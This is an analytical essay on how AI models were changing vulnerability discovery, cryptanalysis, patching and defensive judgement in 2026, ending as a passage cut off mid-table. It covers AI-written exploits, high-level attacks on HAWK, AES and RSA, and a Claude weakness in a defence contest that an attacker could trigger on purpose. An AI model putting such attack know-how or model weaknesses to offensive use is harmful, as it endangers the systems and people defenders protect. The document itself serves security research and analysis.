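Ptacek was right about the pace of discovery. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eight days after his post. By late May, about 50 organisations had used it to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model, whereas Jericho had argued that results like these required considerable training on specific classes of bug.

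He also predicted that agents would soon write full-chain exploits, which get through several layers of defence one after another. A friend at a large vendor doubted it would be so easy. By May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into building blocks and combine them into complete attacks. That is Anthropic's account of its own model, but it fits the exploit benchmarks. The friend was partly right, though. Artificial Intelligence Pulse mentions a flaw that Mythos Preview found but could not turn into a working exploit. It was in a virtual machine monitor, software that keeps several simulated computers on one machine apart. Jericho adds that layers of defence don't protect against an ordinary web flaw that leads straight to a company's database.

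There is less evidence that attackers now target everything. California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says* reports one case, which Google's chief threat analyst called "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but one case with few public details doesn't show that criminals have started systematically attacking the world's neglected routers and printers.

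The evidence shows that AI has taken over much of the search for vulnerabilities, while people spend their time on the results. It does not yet confirm Ptacek's boldest claim, that agents would replace most human vulnerability research.

### Can AI find a new kind of attack?

The most capable researcher Ptacek knows agreed that agents would find zero-days in practically everything, but thought these would be variations on published techniques. Many techniques have never been written down, and nobody knew whether AI could reproduce them. Ptacek accepts that this leaves room for people at the very top of the field, though it may not be much, since in his experience the findings with the most impact tended to be boring. Jericho likewise notes that professional testers still take over corporate networks with old methods, and reserves judgement only on the flaws that sell for a million dollars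 or more. Direct evidence of whether AI can rediscover secret techniques will be hard to get, because the few people who could recognise one have reasons to stay quiet.

*AI and the Artisan Vulnerability Researcher*, by the security vendor Root Evidence, goes further and doubts that AI will reliably invent new attack techniques before people do. Its examples of such techniques include return-oriented programming, in which an attacker assembles an attack from fragments of the target program's own code. A few people invent a technique, others learn it, and eventually tools automate it. Root Evidence expects AI to find the easy flaws until only rare ones remain that specialists alone can find, though it says it has no idea when this will happen.

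This forecast holds only if some flaws remain and people are better than AI at finding them. Mozilla's chief technology officer, quoted by Root Evidence, disputes the first condition because he thinks defects are finite and it is becoming possible to find them all. New software makes finding them all harder. Jericho counted 265 vulnerabilities disclosed in 69 days in a single AI program, OpenClaw.

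Mythos Preview found no new class of flaw in Firefox, which supports Root Evidence. But the results in cryptography, the mathematics used to keep data secret and prove who sent it, suggest the opposite.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents meant to withstand quantum computers. Earlier researchers had proved that HAWK would be easier to attack if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry. Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours of work. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the number of operations needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The human operator wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management. HAWK had survived two years of expert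 review, but its designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK, according to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*.

Anthropic's November results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main new encryption standards, are harder to describe as completing other people's work than the HAWK result, where an earlier proof had shown where to look. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks ignore the extra structure that makes these standards efficient. Anthropic's attack uses that structure, and Ryan calls it "a new line of attack" for researchers to explore.

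Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography don't threaten anyone's data at present. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of the standards. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that US agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat" in recent discoveries by AI companies.

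The claim that AI only recombines known attacks looks doubtful for cryptography but still plausible for software. One possible reason is that cryptographers publish their open problems, which gives a model clear goals, while nobody can list exploit techniques that haven't been invented yet.

### The 1024-bit RSA results

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published two results on RSA, a widely used encryption and signature system. An RSA key contains a large number made by multiplying two secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can impersonate the key's owner. The results concern old keys in which this number is 1,024 bits long. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

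Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that two DeepMind agents forged a signature without learning the secret key, using 391 core-years of computing (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Another group had carried out the same attack on the same key in September, using 1,380 core-years over five months. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 distributed experiments and fixed their errors without anyone debugging by hand. Their computation took 3.2 days, partly because they had up to 300,000 cores.

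Most of the saving came from better code and organisation. The agents also had easier conditions than the September group, as they used a software simulator instead of a real signing device and the test problem was known in advance. The attack needs a signing service that will answer about four billion requests chosen by the attacker, and it fails if the device computes each message's hash, or digital fingerprint, itself. For shorter hashes, DeepMind estimates that a new method is about 1,600 times better than the previous algorithm, but it has not run that method at realistic sizes.

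The other paper describes a cheaper way to factor many keys. After a preparation that costs about as much as breaking one key, each further key costs about a thirtieth of the usual amount. If breaking one key by the old method costs 1 unit, then breaking *n* keys costs roughly

1 + *n*/30

units instead of *n*. Thirty keys would cost about 2 units instead of 30, while a single key would cost slightly more than before. This is also a calculation, and nobody has implemented the algorithm.

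The signature experiment fits Ptacek's jigsaw puzzle well. Agents took over a demanding engineering job and did it better than the previous team. But they worked with cryptographers from Google DeepMind, the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria, and nobody ran the experiment without those experts for comparison. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the agents needed the experts, or who had the ideas. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number in September, which leaves the same questions open.

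### Specialist tools and shared blind spots

Ptacek's friend at the vendor also thought the most successful people in future would be those who could equip agents with specialist tools, such as programs that analyse code mathematically. Carlini's simple scripts are evidence against this because they used no such tools. The cryptographic work relied on software for computation, so the friend was probably right that tools help, but it is less clear that people have to supply them.

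Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer. In its first runs, Mythos Preview reported that there was nothing easy to find. An Anthropic researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and don't try. Claude then rewrote its own harness to search for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three more substantive prompts, telling it to look for new attacks and not to switch to another cipher. Mythos Preview eventually made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so it has no practical use.

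The researcher contributed no cryptography, but without that persistence the search would probably have stopped. Repeated runs ended for the same reason, which also supports the worry in Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece that everyone who relies on the same few models will miss the same things.

Even mediocre human reviewers could remain useful if their misses are independent of the model's. Suppose a model misses 10 percent of the flaws in a program. A second run with exactly the same blind spots would find none of the remaining flaws. A person who misses 40 percent of flaws, independently of the model, would find most of them, leaving only 4 percent of all the flaws undiscovered.

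Another company's model might do as well as the person, though, and the opinion piece itself accepts "a different model, a different method or a different mind". Even copies of one model can differ usefully. During the HAWK work, one agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible and another made it work. The strength of the argument depends on how much different models' blind spots overlap, and the piece gives no measurements of this. For now, the argument supports variety more than it supports using people in particular.

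### Validation and scoping

The Reformed Analyst, in a reply to Ptacek, argues that people will move from finding flaws to validating and prioritising them. Whether validation stays human depends mostly on whether someone can run the result. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish, so a successful run is most of the evidence that it works. Nobody can run the AES attack, so people had to check the reasoning. Mythos Preview found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They weren't cryptographers, and specialists might have been quicker. But even CIRG's specialists used AI to optimise the lattice attack and estimate the resources it would need.

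Most software exploits are more like HAWK. Human validation also becomes harder to justify as models improve. Suppose a reviewer spends two hours on each report. When nine reports in ten are false, catching one false report takes about 2.2 hours. At Mythos Preview's false-report rate of 9.4 percent, it takes about 21 hours. Correcting the model's severity ratings is still worthwhile, but it will matter less if those ratings improve. The Reformed Analyst, who writes marketing content for security vendors, concedes that human checking can't keep up with the volume and expects people to move on again, this time from validation, as the products become more reliable.

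Penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to attack its own systems, starts with scoping. Both sides agree which systems the testers may attack, when, and what they must leave alone. The hospital might let testers attack its billing system on a weekend and forbid them to touch a ventilator. An AI could draft the scope if it had an accurate list of the hospital's systems, but someone with authority over those systems has to give permission. This is a claim about mandate, but the person who gives permission works for the customer and need not be a penetration tester, so the requirement brings testing firms little business.

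### Bounties, paid tests and commercial interests

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for valid reports of vulnerabilities. When Ptacek wrote in March, open-source developers had been complaining for about 18 months about worthless AI-generated reports, and he expected real ones to replace them, but both kinds now arrive together. In response, HackerOne, the bounty company behind the Infosecurity Magazine piece, now gives priority to reports from researchers with a record of valid, reproducible and original findings. This saves reviewers' time, but everyone else waits longer, which makes it harder for newcomers to get started.

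HackerOne argues that human researchers are in no danger, because it paid them more than $47 million in half a year, over 25 percent more than a year earlier. But the company's business depends on those researchers, and its total doesn't separate bounties for flaws they found themselves from bounties for flaws their AI found. HackerOne also says that easy findings now pay less and that the growth is uneven, which fits the view that AI has taken over the routine work.

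Penetration testing firms have similar reasons for optimism, though Feil (2026), in *AI, hacking and the end of the world*, is unusually candid. Feil runs Synacktiv, a French testing firm with more than 200 specialists, and reports a surge in demand for its assessments in 2026. He asks whether this is a lasting market for human verification or "a last run before the AI takeover". He also mentions his father, a photocomposer whose trade was virtually obsolete by 2000. The surge fits either answer, because customers who fear AI attackers will want more tests whether humans or AI perform them. If customers began to accept reports from an AI with no human tester behind it, that would show the surge was a last run.

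AI laboratories have an interest in the opposite conclusion. Anthropic sells the models and a product for scanning code, and it chooses which discoveries to announce. Outsiders have confirmed HAWK and the 1,587 real flaws, so the successes are probably not invented, but these confirmations don't show how often the models failed. CIRG has asked the laboratories to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each, which would help show where human researchers still have an advantage.

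## Fixing flaws

Remediation covers everything from the report of a flaw to its removal from every running system. Someone has to triage the report, then write, test, approve, release and install a patch, and confirm that it worked. Some delays come from a lack of skill, and better AI removes them. Others come from waiting for permission, for a supplier, for a time when a machine can be shut down, or for a technician to reach the device. These delays would remain even if AI wrote perfect patches.

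### Triage

Much of triage now consists of correcting errors in AI-written reports. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers 34 Anthropic reports to curl, of which the maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had nine left to assess.

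Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2 percent covers only findings that outside security firms reviewed. VulnCheck attributes the curl reports to OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also counts duplicates as true positives, along with real bugs that maintainers decide not to fix. Anthropic's rate and curl's figure can therefore both be right, though they seem to conflict, but 94.2 percent is not the share of reports that a maintainer will find worth acting on.

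Better models should produce fewer false alarms and more sensible ratings. But the project's maintainers would still have to decide which bugs count as security flaws, because a real bug can fall outside what the software promises to protect against.

Maintainers' time is scarce too. According to Gascón's *Newsletter #017* (2026), unpaid volunteers do most of the triage and patching for JavaScript software. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many of these projects, paused its vulnerability handling from 17 September to 6 October to give people a rest. No emergency came up, and September was still its busiest month for published vulnerabilities. Since late October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues. An AI could also triage for these volunteers, if they were willing to rely on it. But Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service to projects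 that already keep up with serious reports, so the projects furthest behind benefit least.

### Writing and testing the patch

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that worked without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. DARPA put the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes and the average cost at about $152 per task (one piece of code to analyse).

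These systems ran on models from mid-2025, so their remaining failures are weak evidence of what AI can't repair in December 2026. The organisers also made the work easier than usual by supplying each program in a form that a machine could build and test. A maintainer who inherited a 20-year-old program with hardly any tests would first have to get it into that form, though AI can help with that too.

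Tests can show that a patch blocks an exploit and preserves the behaviour the program's developers thought to check, but not that nobody relied on the behaviour it changed. Suppose the maintainer of the hospital's image library patches it to reject the unusual kind of file that triggered the flaw. The patch passes every test, but one old X-ray machine has always produced files of that kind, and the radiologists can no longer open its scans. A more capable AI wouldn't have caught this without examples of the hospital's own files, which the hospital may not be allowed to share. It could have caught the problem by testing the patch inside the hospital on a copy of the scan system, if the hospital had one.

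### Approval and release

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox in spring 2026, which shows how quickly people can approve fixes when there are few other obstacles. Mozilla's rules require a second developer to review each change and its security staff to approve the timing of the most serious fixes, so people most likely approved all 271. Mozilla faced few other obstacles because it owns the code, pays many of the people who work on it and distributes updates that install themselves by default.

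Other companies that repair their own code have also moved quickly. By late May, three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security product, customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security* page, the AI writes a patch and prepares it for review, but "Nothing ships without your approval." The product ran Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of this difference to who owns the code, since companies can change their own while outsiders have to go through volunteers. The two counts cover different flaws, so the size of the gap means little, but greater skill can't be why the weaker model led to more repairs.

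Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the open-source figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November:

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

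The share of flaws patched doubled, while the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Over those 23 weeks, maintainers received about 150 additional reports a week and patched about 23. The true gap may differ somewhat because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its count and may miss patches that maintainers release without an advisory.

VulnCheck reports a much lower fix rate, with only 217 of 37,966 findings fixed, 15 of them since September. Cornelißen attributes the disagreement to different ways of counting. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix. VulnCheck also divides by all the candidates the models produced, most of which nobody has sent to a maintainer. The fairer measure of how maintainers are coping is 629 out of 5,087. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, but it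 is right that delay wastes effort. In its September count, maintainers had already patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them.

Part of the delay is on Anthropic's side. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic also says it lacks the capacity to report many confirmed bugs, and calls human triage the rate-limiting step. In May it estimated that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws already patched, and 455 of the 530 serious ones were still open at the time, so the eventual average will be longer.

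By convention, people who find a flaw keep it secret for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update. But open-source developers work in public, and a small code change can reveal the flaw it fixes. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits, which makes secrecy less useful and fast releases more important. If Madhavapeddy is right, delays in approving finished patches have become more dangerous.

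### How a backlog grows

Suppose a company receives 400 valid findings a week and can fix 30, so its backlog grows by 370 a week. If AI writes and tests every patch and a person only has to approve it, which takes 15 minutes, one person can approve 150 patches in a 37.5-hour week, and three people can keep up with all 400. If approval took two hours, the company would need 22 people. The number of people needed therefore depends mostly on how long a proper check takes, and people who approve 150 patches a week may stop checking properly.

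Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models this kind of backlog as a queue. In slightly simplified notation, the number of findings that arrive each week is

a = θ × k × λ × U

where U is the number of undiscovered flaws, λ is the share of them that people find in a week without AI, k is how many times faster AI makes the search, and θ is the fraction of findings worth acting on. If the organisation can repair at most μ flaws a week, the backlog stays under control only if

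average a < average μ

For a given stock of undiscovered flaws, this puts a limit on how much faster discovery can become before repair falls behind:

k = μ ÷ (θ × λ × U)

If a program has 4,000 undiscovered flaws and people find 0.5 percent of them a week, they find 20 a week. If every finding is worth fixing, a team that can repair 30 a week will keep up unless discovery speeds up by more than 50 percent.

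Faster discovery also uses up the stock of old flaws, so the number of findings eventually falls. Faghani distinguishes a temporary shock, as AI works through flaws accumulated over years, from a permanent flow that depends on how quickly developers introduce new ones. If the same program gains 20 new flaws a week and AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the team receives 200 findings in the first week. The number of undiscovered flaws then falls towards 400, where a search that finds 5 percent of them each week turns up 20 again.

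In between, AI has uncovered 3,600 extra flaws. The team can fix only ten more flaws a week than the permanent flow of new ones, so clearing the extra flaws takes 360 weeks, or nearly seven years. If AI writes the patches and one person approves 150 a week, the backlog is gone in about 14 weeks. AI is still finding more than 100 new flaws a week then, but within about two years that falls to roughly 20, and approving their patches takes five hours a week.

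Even if every patch always needs human approval, the current surge in reports is a poor guide to how many people that work will occupy later. The long-term rate of reports could rise if AI helps developers write more code with as many flaws per line as before, or fall if AI catches the flaws before release. The example also leaves out everyone who has to install the patches.

Faghani also simulated attacks spreading through 260 connected systems after discovery had become eight times as fast. In a network with a few heavily connected hubs, doubling repair capacity brought a measure of overall risk to 0.657. Segmentation, which divides a network to make it harder for an intruder to move through it, left the measure at 0.828, and the two together brought it to 0.623. Risk was therefore lower with faster repair than with segmentation, although the paper's abstract states that segmentation can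 work better in networks with hubs. Faghani assumed the key parameters instead of measuring them in real organisations, so the results don't give a hospital reason to prefer either approach. The requirement that repairs keep up with newly discovered flaws doesn't depend on those assumptions.

### Installing the patch and confirming that it worked

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covers the annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which found that even state-linked hackers often exploit flaws that have a patch available but not yet installed. Writing patches better or faster would not have stopped those attacks.

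When developers fix flaws faster, this step can become harder, because someone has to fit more patches into the hospital's few outage windows. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month of autumn 2026. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

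AI can shorten the work around installing patches by testing them on a copy of the system, predicting which ones will conflict and combining a month of patches into one outage. It can't make a scanner's manufacturer certify a patch, or restart a server while a ward is using it. For those machines, the hospital can only wait, replace the equipment or cut it off from the network, and someone with the authority to accept the risk has to choose.

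Confirming the repair depends mostly on access. A person or an AI has to know where every copy of the program runs, log in, check the version and make sure the old one isn't still in memory. An AI could do this across thousands of machines in minutes if it had a complete inventory and the right credentials, but without them it could not confirm the repair any better than the staff could.

### The PHP emergency

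In October 2026, a single repair ran into almost all of these delays. PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of roughly 70 percent of websites. Two flaws in it, together called PHP2Shell, let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in.

People had known about some of the PHP bugs for two years. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so the bugs went unfixed. According to the PHP Foundation's account in *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), maintainers knew about one of the flaws that year but could not agree on a fix. Both accounts could be true, since a disagreement can easily drag on while a bug seems harmless. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the maintainers who knew about the flaw as a small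 team. The foundation now wants companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security.

Then the security firm Calif, with help from AI, built working exploits. The 2024 triage decision was based on what attackers could do at the time, so it became wrong even though the code hadn't changed. Many projects must have old bugs on file that somebody dismissed for the same reason. AI could recheck them with little effort, which would be a good use of its skill, though it would also lengthen the queue.

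The PHP project released its patches on 21 October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the release. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes patching around the world. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new package and how to check that it had installed. With a good inventory, they could have answered most of those questions.

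The fixes were for PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, but Arghire found many servers running outdated versions. Updating an old server can mean moving to a newer generation of PHP, which may break the website's own code.

Whittaker concludes that the world largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Once people agreed that it was an emergency, they made repairs at enormous scale in days, while still making triage decisions. In *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports a further flaw that had no emergency patch.

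Disagreement among the maintainers, much more than the difficulty of writing code, caused the delay in 2024. AI could probably have drafted several acceptable fixes, but the maintainers would still have argued over which to use. An exploit that AI helped to produce ended the argument. Greater technical skill can therefore sometimes indirectly end a delay over a decision that only maintainers have the authority to make, by making the danger of indecision obvious to everyone involved.

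### Chismon's case for human approval

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. His September post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from a maxim by the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are ...".

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders, says UK official* (Martin, 2026) gives the rest of the argument. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit works or the malicious program reports back, but defenders often get no such signal. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, while defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A bad patch can cut off remote access for a whole company, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business from working. Because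 mistakes can do so much damage and success is so hard to measure, Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

Chismon doesn't reject automation. The NCSC post offers a framework for rating automated actions by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. He advises organisations to begin with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence, and treats safe autonomous defence as an unsolved research problem rather than an impossibility.

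His claim about success signals is too strong when applied to writing patches. A test can show whether a patch stops a known exploit, and the AI Cyber Challenge showed that machines can use this signal without help. The claim fits the later steps much better, because no test can show that a hospital is secure, and the first sign that a patch broke something may be a phone call from a ward.

A person can also be accountable for an action without reviewing it. If a company's laptops update themselves overnight, the head of IT is responsible for those updates without having looked at any of them. Accountability is a reason to have a person who chose the arrangement and can end it. Having a person approve every patch is justified only if the approvals prevent more harm than the delay causes.

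The NCSC itself seems to expect less human approval in future. In an update reported by Computer Weekly, the agency's deputy technology chief foresees AI agents that find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention. The agency has £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of such agents, though that phase will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. The NCSC's annual report says defenders will keep the structural advantage because they own the systems and can monitor and change them. Chismon argues that this power to change systems is hard to hand to a machine, so the two views are compatible.

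### When approval costs more than it saves

An organisation could decide whether to keep human approval of patches by comparing the expected losses that review prevents with those its delays cause. Suppose one automated patch in 200 breaks a hospital's booking system, at a cost of $20,000, and a human reviewer would catch half of these. Review then saves an average of $50 per patch. If it delays each patch by three days, and the chance of a $2 million break-in during that time is one in 10,000, the delay costs an average of $200 per patch. The hospital would do better without review, even though the reviewer catches some faulty patches.

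A failure in a system that controls equipment on a ward might cost $1 million. At that cost, the same review saves $2,500 per patch and is well worth the delay. So organisations will probably delegate approval one kind of system at a time, starting where a failure is cheap and easy to undo. Most people stopped approving web browser updates years ago, for example. Chismon's five factors are a reasonable guide to the order of delegation.

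The hospital's main difficulty is that it knows none of these probabilities. A clean record can show that patches rarely fail, but it takes time to build. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one patch in 1,000 causes serious damage, an organisation needs about 3,000 patches in a row without such a failure. At 150 patches a week, that takes 20 weeks. A large company could manage that pace but a small hospital could not, so small organisations would have to rely on someone else's record.

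Averages can also hide a rare disaster. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A supplier can limit this danger by updating a few machines first and stopping if they fail. This takes hours, whereas human approval of every patch might take weeks. It would probably have caught the CrowdStrike fault, because the crashes were immediate, but it offers much less protection against a patch that slowly corrupts records.

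The harm from waiting is even less certain. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, which suggests that most patches can wait without harm. By November, British officials had not yet seen attacks rise in step with discoveries. On those figures, approving patches by hand is still defensible. But nobody knows in advance which vulnerabilities attackers will choose, and the PHP flaws went from harmless to urgent within a year. If attacks do rise, the delay from routine human approval will quickly become more harmful, and organisations with well-tested automatic repair and a reliable way to undo it will have the strongest reason to stop requiring that approval.

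## Judging adversaries and deciding what to protect

To decide what to patch, monitor or disconnect, defenders have to guess what an opponent wants, what it will do next and what it is trying to make them believe. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think this adversarial judgement distinguishes elite security professionals from average hackers. It's hard to test as a whole, but most of its parts can be tested separately.

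### Five questions about one login

In a hypothetical case, someone logs in to a hospital's network at 2 a.m. with a scanner manufacturer's maintenance account and copies a list of staff accounts.

The analyst first wants to know what this person intends, since it could be a technician or a thief. The logs help, and so do ordinary facts such as whether maintenance was due. An AI can read the logs, but not yet reliably. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested how well models could find intruders in raw Windows logs, and the best model reached the passing mark for only 5 of 13 attack tactics. Newer models may well do better. The maintenance schedule may be in an email account that the AI can't open, but an administrator can give it access.

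Predicting the intruder's next move requires a map of what the account can reach and some knowledge of how similar intruders have behaved. The hospital can give an AI both. Nobody on the defending side knows the intruder's plan, which may change anyway once the defenders react.

To spot deception, the analyst needs to know which records the intruder could have written or altered, and needs at least one source the intruder can't tamper with. The hospital could provide both to an AI too.

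Attribution, working out who is behind an attack, is harder. Code, servers and working hours are clues, but other attackers can imitate them. Governments usually hold the stronger evidence, such as intercepted messages, and are unlikely to share it with a hospital's analysts or its AI. RAND saw one AI model take advantage of the progress a different model had already made in a system, and warns that this could complicate attribution further.

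Finally, someone has to rank what the hospital must protect. An AI can work out from network traffic which systems depend on which others, but the traffic doesn't show how bad it would be to lose each one.

In an exercise, hired attackers can write down their aims, next steps and tricks in advance, and graders can compare these with what a person or an AI concluded. But graders have no such record for checking a judgment about how much the hospital should care about each loss.

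### Contests with opponents who fight back

The contests described so far mostly involved static targets. In attack-and-defence contests, each side breaks into the other's systems while protecting its own, so it faces an opponent who reacts.

In August 2016, DARPA had seven automated systems play such a contest against each other. They played 96 rounds in just over nine hours, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million and an invitation to play human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference that same weekend. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, predicted that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016).

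Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, but its 72,047 points were close to the 73,368 of the team above it. The winner scored 113,555. The organisers, LegitBS (2016), who reported these scores, also noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. The result is a decade old, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

Anthropic entered Claude in two rounds of a 2025 student contest in which teams defend a network against human attackers. Claude placed 10th of 28 and then 6th of 9. It had some advantages, because the attackers targeted it less aggressively in the first round and it had no physical devices to defend in the second. It never managed to use one server, which showed every visitor an animated aquarium. The animation filled its working memory, and the summary Claude left for its next session omitted what it had been trying to do. Newer models can probably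 handle the animation, but an attacker who discovered a similar weakness in a current model could trigger it deliberately.

More recent evidence comes from CyberArena, a tournament of 466 valid matches between AI agents. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarises a paper on the tournament by researchers from 2077AI, UC Berkeley, UC Santa Cruz, UC Santa Barbara and elsewhere. Twelve combinations of model and harness played matches of three 20-minute rounds. The organisers' platform planted new targets at the start of each round, and patches carried over between rounds. An agent lost points if it shut down its own service to protect itself. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 78.6 points, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 73.8.

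Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight GLM-5.3 could all solve the same 30 challenges when nobody was defending the target. By the third round of real matches, they succeeded on only 52, 37 and 35 percent of them, respectively. The agents also had to look after their own services, which may explain some of the drop, but this suggests that tests without defenders can greatly overstate how well an attacker will do.

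In one match, Sol broke into Opus 4.8's service after 0.7 minutes and patched its own at 1.2 minutes. Opus had found the same flaw and two variants of it, but it combined the three fixes and didn't install them until 18.9 minutes, long after the theft. This looks like a failure of adversarial judgement more than of technical skill, because Opus did the more thorough repair when it should have acted as if its opponent was already breaking in.

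No people played in CyberArena, so it can't show whether a human would have judged the opponent better. A defender's results also depend heavily on who is attacking. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), one simulated defender averaged about −99 points against one attacker and −1,116 against another, where a score nearer zero is better. In the simulations in *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), defenders that modelled how the attacker reasons did better on all but the smallest networks, but the type of attacker made a larger difference. A human analyst with ten years' experience of ransomware gangs might similarly struggle against a patient spy.

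### Agents that use game theory

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to give agents strategic judgement directly. While an agent works, a language model reads its log and draws an attack graph, which maps the steps an intruder could take from an entry point to a target. A program then calculates an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Another step adds a short summary of the result to the agent's instructions. The cycle repeats about every 80 tool calls.

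A small example shows why an equilibrium differs from a forecast. A hospital can watch either its suppliers' connection or its staff email, and it always catches an intruder on the route it is watching. An unnoticed break-in costs $900,000 through the suppliers' connection and $100,000 through email. If the hospital watches the suppliers' connection with probability p, the attacker does equally well on both routes when

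900,000 × (1 − p) = 100,000 × p

This gives p = 0.9, and an expected loss of $90,000 whichever route the attacker chooses. By the same reasoning, the attacker uses email nine times out of ten. A forecaster who had studied this attacker would correctly predict email. But a hospital that acted on the forecast by always watching email would lose $900,000 as soon as the attacker noticed and switched routes.

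An example in the paper shows the same pattern, with the attacker going through the database 67 percent of the time and the defender making 67 percent of its inspections on the other route. The method also assumes that the attacker gains as much as the defender loses. That is doubtful for a criminal who wants a ransom and doesn't care how many scans the hospital cancels.

The researchers tested the digests in 44 attempts to exploit a well-known flaw from 2014 called Shellshock:

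| Guidance | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 15 | 13.3% |
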